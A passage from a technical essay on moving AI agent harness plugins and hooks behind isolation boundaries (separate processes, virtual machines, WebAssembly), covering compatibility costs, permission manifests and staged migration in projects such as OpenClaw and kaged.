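A hook inside the harness's process can alter the harness's own objects. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, a hook cancels a tool call by setting a field on the event object it receives. It can also swap the tool in the event for another, which the framework then runs. A cancellation is a boolean or a short string, so an isolated hook could send it as a message. A replacement tool is a live object with its own code, which a message can't carry. The hook would have to name a tool the harness already has, and a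 plugin that builds tools as it runs would need a redesign.

Some hooks also have to return their result within the same function call. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes two, both of which run just before OpenClaw saves a message. If either returns a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a later result, OpenClaw logs a warning and ignores it. If the hook ran in another process or a virtual machine, OpenClaw would have to send it a request and make the saving code wait for the response. A WebAssembly plugin in the Gateway's process could still return its result within the call.

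Hooks also rely on the surrounding machine. They may load native modules, which are libraries of compiled machine code that JavaScript programs often use for speed. An author can add almost any JavaScript package from the npm registry with one line, and those packages may open files or network connections themselves. A hook that publishes software may read the user's login from a file in the home directory.

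A token gate doesn't break existing plugins if they can bypass it, so the table assumes that the gate's plugins run in a separate process, which the operating system blocks from accessing the developer's files and the network. The virtual machine holds only the plugin.

| The hook relies on | Token gate and separate process | Virtual machine | WebAssembly runtime | What a fix takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
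| Shared objects it can alter | Fails | Fails | Fails | A few lines for plain data, a redesign for live objects |
| Immediate return values | Fails | Fails | Works inside the harness's process | Changes to the harness wherever it calls the hook |
| Native modules | Work until they open a file or connection | Work if a version exists for the guest's system | Fail | Recompiling the source code, or finding a substitute |
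| Any npm package | Works until it opens a file or connection | Works once installed in the guest | Works only with a JavaScript engine in the sandbox and no ungranted functions | Replacing the packages that need more |
| The user's paths and logins | Fail without a token | Missing unless the developer shares them | Missing unless the harness grants them | Writing permissions and handling logins on the host |

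Nobody appears to have measured how long such conversions take, so the last column describes the kind of work rather than the hours needed. npm packages are easier to convert for V8 isolates than for WebAssembly, because isolates run JavaScript directly. However, isolates lack Node's functions for files and native modules unless the host supplies equivalents.

### Old programs behind new boundaries

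A virtual machine gives a program what it expects from a computer, including a kernel, a disk and other programs it can start. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) compare virtual machines with Linux containers and WebAssembly in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*. They conclude that only virtual machines can package complex applications unmodified when those applications depend closely on a particular operating system.

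A shell-command hook already receives its event as text and replies in text, so the harness can send the same text into a virtual machine and adjust the file paths. A function hook, however, holds references to objects in the harness's memory. If the hook runs in a virtual machine and the harness stays outside, the hook breaks because it can no longer access that memory. The same restriction protects the harness's credentials.

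Putting the whole harness in the virtual machine lets function hooks run unchanged, because a hook and the objects it alters are in the same memory again. But the plugin also regains access to everything the harness holds. The developer therefore has to choose between running a function hook unchanged and separating it from the harness.

Even a sandbox around the whole harness can break plugins if it is strict. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which confines all of OpenClaw with operating-system rules, removes compilers from the installation and makes the agent's home directory read-only. A plugin would probably fail there if it compiles a native module during installation or saves its settings in the home directory.

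WebAssembly requires more work because it can't run existing programs unchanged. A native module contains instructions for one type of processor and system calls for one operating system's kernel, and a WebAssembly runtime accepts neither. A developer with the source code can often recompile a library that only does calculations. If the library also starts other programs or opens connections, the developer has to replace those parts with calls to host functions. JavaScript and Python plugins usually need a whole language engine inside the sandbox.

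Shell scripts are the hardest to move because they mostly start other programs. *ADR-0008* (2026) records the decision to reject WebAssembly for plugins in kaged, a self-hosted program for running agents. According to the record, many of the likely plugins were shell scripts, and converting them would have meant "a complete rewrite".

Code already in WebAssembly may still need converting. The *Wasm Sandbox* plugin for OpenClaw runs only WebAssembly components, so an author has to convert an ordinary module first, which takes one command.

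The formatter could run in a V8 isolate with few changes, because Prettier has a browser version that formats text without touching any files. A plugin that called Black, the Python formatter, would need a Python engine in its sandbox.

### The formatter's hook as a message

The code below shows the formatter's hook before and after conversion. It is a simplified example and doesn't use any real harness's interface.

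```js
// Before: runs inside the harness and edits its object
function afterEdit(event) {
  event.file.text = format(event.file.text, event.project.style);
}

// After: receives a copy and returns a proposed change
async function afterEdit(message) {
  const text = await format(message.text, message.style);
  return { basedOn: message.hash, newText: text };
}
```

In the new version, the harness sends the formatter a message containing a copy of the file's text, the style settings and a hash of the text. The formatter changes its own copy and returns the result with the hash. The harness runs the same checks as it does for an isolated runtime, and if somebody has edited the file in the meantime, it discards the result and sends a new message.

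The conversion takes only a few lines because the formatter needs just two pieces of data. The old `event` object might also have given plugins access to the rest of the project or to the harness's settings. The harness's developers now have to decide which of these to include in the message, and any plugin that used something they leave out stops working.

An unconverted hook might fail without an error. It would change the text in its own copy of the event and return nothing, so the harness would leave the file unchanged. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* already advises authors to return changes explicitly instead of altering an object in place.

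The harness could provide an adapter so that some authors don't have to convert their hooks. The adapter would run the old hook on a copy of the event in the plugin's own process, compare the copy before and after, and send back the difference as a proposal. This would work for hooks that edit text or settings, but not for hooks that call functions on a live object, because those functions wouldn't work on the copy.

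Separate copies can also change how plugins combine. Before a tool call, OpenClaw gives each hook a copy of the original event and uses the last arguments a hook returns. Suppose one plugin adds a licence notice to the text the agent is about to write, and the formatter then changes the quotation marks. Both changes would survive if the plugins edited one shared object, but with separate copies the formatter's version replaces the first plugin's, and the notice is lost. OpenClaw avoids this for messages it is about to save by passing each hook's result to the next hook.

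### OpenClaw's commitment to older plugins

OpenClaw has many plugins, so it cannot drop its old plugin interface as easily as a harness with few could. Its guidance for existing external plugins is "Keep hook-based integrations working; this is the compatibility baseline." Plugins that register only hooks remain supported. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation labelled them "legacy hook-only", but a newer version calls them "hook-only". OpenClaw prefers that its own new plugins register the features they supply.

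Even small removals take a lot of checking. OpenClaw's *Compatibility policy and records* describes a review on 22 July 2026 of 426 published plugins that connect OpenClaw to chat services. The maintainers wanted to remove old field names from a shared type definition, a change that affects how plugins compile but not how they run. They deleted 21 fields that no published plugin read and kept 22 that at least one plugin still read. Moving every hook out of the Gateway's process would affect far more code.

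The commitment has limits, because OpenClaw describes all its plugin interfaces as experimental and has a procedure for retiring them. OpenClaw's *Plugin compatibility* sets out the steps: add a replacement, keep the old behaviour working through an adapter, warn authors, document and test both versions, and remove the old one after an announced period, which should be no longer than three months. On 30 September, for example, the maintainers approved removing an old interface to stored sessions, and users of plugins that depended on it had to update those plugins before updating OpenClaw.

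OpenClaw is already making a change that resembles part of what isolation would require. At present a plugin can give OpenClaw a small function that decides whether to delete a stored value, and OpenClaw runs the function and the deletion in a single database transaction. OpenClaw is replacing these functions with operations that consist only of data. The functions will work until 31 December 2026 and will be removed in the first stable release of January 2027. The purpose is to move database work off the Gateway's main thread, but data can also cross a process boundary, which a function inside a transaction can't easily do. The project will therefore have done some of the conversion needed for isolation even if it never isolates plugins.

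### SideKernel and four other microVM products

Developers who put the whole harness in a microVM keep their hooks but may run into other problems. In October 2026 Prasakis presented SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. In the informal survey of 80 people that found fewer than 40% of agent users running a sandbox, 33 people were current or former sandbox users. When asked what made sandboxes difficult, eight of the 33 mentioned setting up tools and logins again, eight mentioned network ports, and seven mentioned sharing files with the host.

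Six of the seven people who had given up their sandbox said its security benefit was not worth the effort. But 21 of the 35 who had never used one had never considered it, so better compatibility might keep existing users without attracting many new ones. The sample was small and leaned towards security professionals, so these numbers are only a rough guide to which problems matter.

Prasakis then compared five products using 23 tests. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do a certain task. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 tests each, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each. Prasakis built SideKernel, did the scoring, and wrote the tests from the same complaints that had guided SideKernel's design. The totals also give every task equal weight and don't reflect how awkward each one is to do.

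None of the five sandbox products notified a program in the sandbox when someone edited a shared file on the host. A formatter that waits for such notifications would miss every change the developer made in an ordinary editor. Microsandbox and SmolVM did not carry file permissions into the sandbox, so a hook's script might arrive without permission to run. SideKernel also runs Linux inside the sandbox, so a plugin that calls certain macOS commands won't find them there.

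SideKernel was the only product to copy the user's Claude Code plugins into the sandbox automatically. This removes a common annoyance, but it would also copy in any hostile plugin. SideKernel's `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, so it could also keep a hostile plugin's changes.

### The work of writing permissions

A converted plugin still needs a list of what it may do. If the list omits something the plugin needs, the plugin can't complete legitimate work, as happened in a few of AgentCap's ordinary tasks, but a list that allows too much provides little protection.

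A missing permission can make a plugin produce the wrong output without an obvious failure. Prettier looks for style settings in the edited file's folder and then in the folders above it. If a project's settings call for single quotes but the manifest lets Prettier read only the edited file, it would find no settings, apply its defaults and change the single quotes to double quotes. A narrow function such as `read_style_settings` would let it read the settings without access to the whole project, but someone has to write and maintain that function.

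The sample manifest in kaged's design record may have a gap of this kind. It describes a plugin that lists, installs and removes presets. The manifest lets the plugin read one folder and run Bash scripts there, but not write files or use the network. Installing a preset would therefore fail if the plugin had to download or save it. Under kaged's rules, if a plugin tries to write outside its permitted folders, kaged stops the plugin and records the event.

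Plugin authors know best what their code needs, but they have a reason to request too many permissions, because users report a bug when an action is refused and don't complain when a permission goes unused. Users have an interest in granting fewer permissions but usually know less about the code. A practical compromise is for the author to list the permissions and for the harness to flag any that the plugin has never used.

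Plugin authors may also have to repeat this work for each harness. The Agentic AI Foundation's Agent Plugins 1.0 defines a common package format and manifest, so compatible harnesses can load the same package, but it leaves permissions to each harness. A formatter's author could publish one package for several harnesses but would still need a separate permission list for each harness that enforced its own permissions.

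### Moving plugins in stages

A harness could spread these changes over several releases:

1. Each plugin gets a manifest that lists the files, destinations and functions it needs. The harness doesn't enforce it yet.
2. The harness logs every action that the manifest doesn't cover, and authors correct their lists.
3. The harness moves plugins into separate processes, with adapters for hooks that still expect a shared object.
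4. The harness blocks unlisted actions, starting with new plugins and extending the rule to old ones on an announced date.

Logging alone can't produce a complete list of the permissions a plugin needs. OpenClaw records which outdated functions a plugin uses while it runs, and warns that code that never runs leaves no record. A log of permissions would have the same gap, so a plugin that renews a login once a month might appear not to need the network.

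Logging in the harness's own process also records only the calls that a plugin makes through the harness's functions, because the operating system can't distinguish files the plugin opens from files the harness opens. The harness should log again after plugins move to separate processes, before it starts blocking anything. Somebody has to review that log before it is turned into permissions. Otherwise, a plugin that read the SSH key during the trial would be allowed to keep reading it.

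No harness appears to have gone through all four stages. OpenClaw enforces manifests for a few sensitive hooks, but the plugins that use them still run in the Gateway's process. According to *Plugin SDK migration*, a plugin can rewrite tool results before the model reads them only if the user has explicitly enabled the plugin and its manifest declares this function. OpenClaw rejects undeclared registrations, but it does not treat installed plugins as isolated from one another. The rule lets users see what a plugin is meant to do and catches mistakes, but it doesn't confine hostile code.

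ZeroClaw, another agent program, added a new plugin system beside the old one. ZeroClaw's *WASM Plugin Runtime Design (Capability-Segmented, WASI Preview 2)* (2026) outlines a plan for WebAssembly plugins that would start with no permissions, with the existing in-process code kept as a fallback. Support for hooks was the second of six steps in the plan. The first version, described in ZeroClaw's *WASM Plugin Runtime (Experimental)*, was off by default and covered tools and connections to model providers. Its listed features did not include hooks. Later ZeroClaw documentation describes WebAssembly plugins for tools and chat channels. This approach breaks no existing code, but it leaves that code with all its old permissions.

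kaged began with isolation and still had to make an exception. On 21 May 2026 it adopted manifests and separate processes for all plugins, including its own, and explicitly ruled out a trusted group. Four days later it added one. These "system plugins" run inside kaged's main process without a sandbox, and only the person who operates kaged can install them.

Some hooks needed kaged's internal state, such as login steps, startup and shutdown, and connection handling. Exposing that state through messages would have required a new internal event system, and sandboxed plugins would have received sensitive login data anyway. The first system plugin was about 30 lines long and sent a launch address to another service. On 27 May, kaged's *Spec* listed the separate processes as built, but the part that turns a manifest into sandbox rules was unfinished.

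kaged was a new project with few plugins to protect, so its exception can't be blamed on old code. An established harness would probably need more exceptions of this kind. It could still isolate simple plugins such as the formatter first, and reserve in-process access for the few that work with logins and connections. Those few would need the closest review, because a hostile one could do the most damage.
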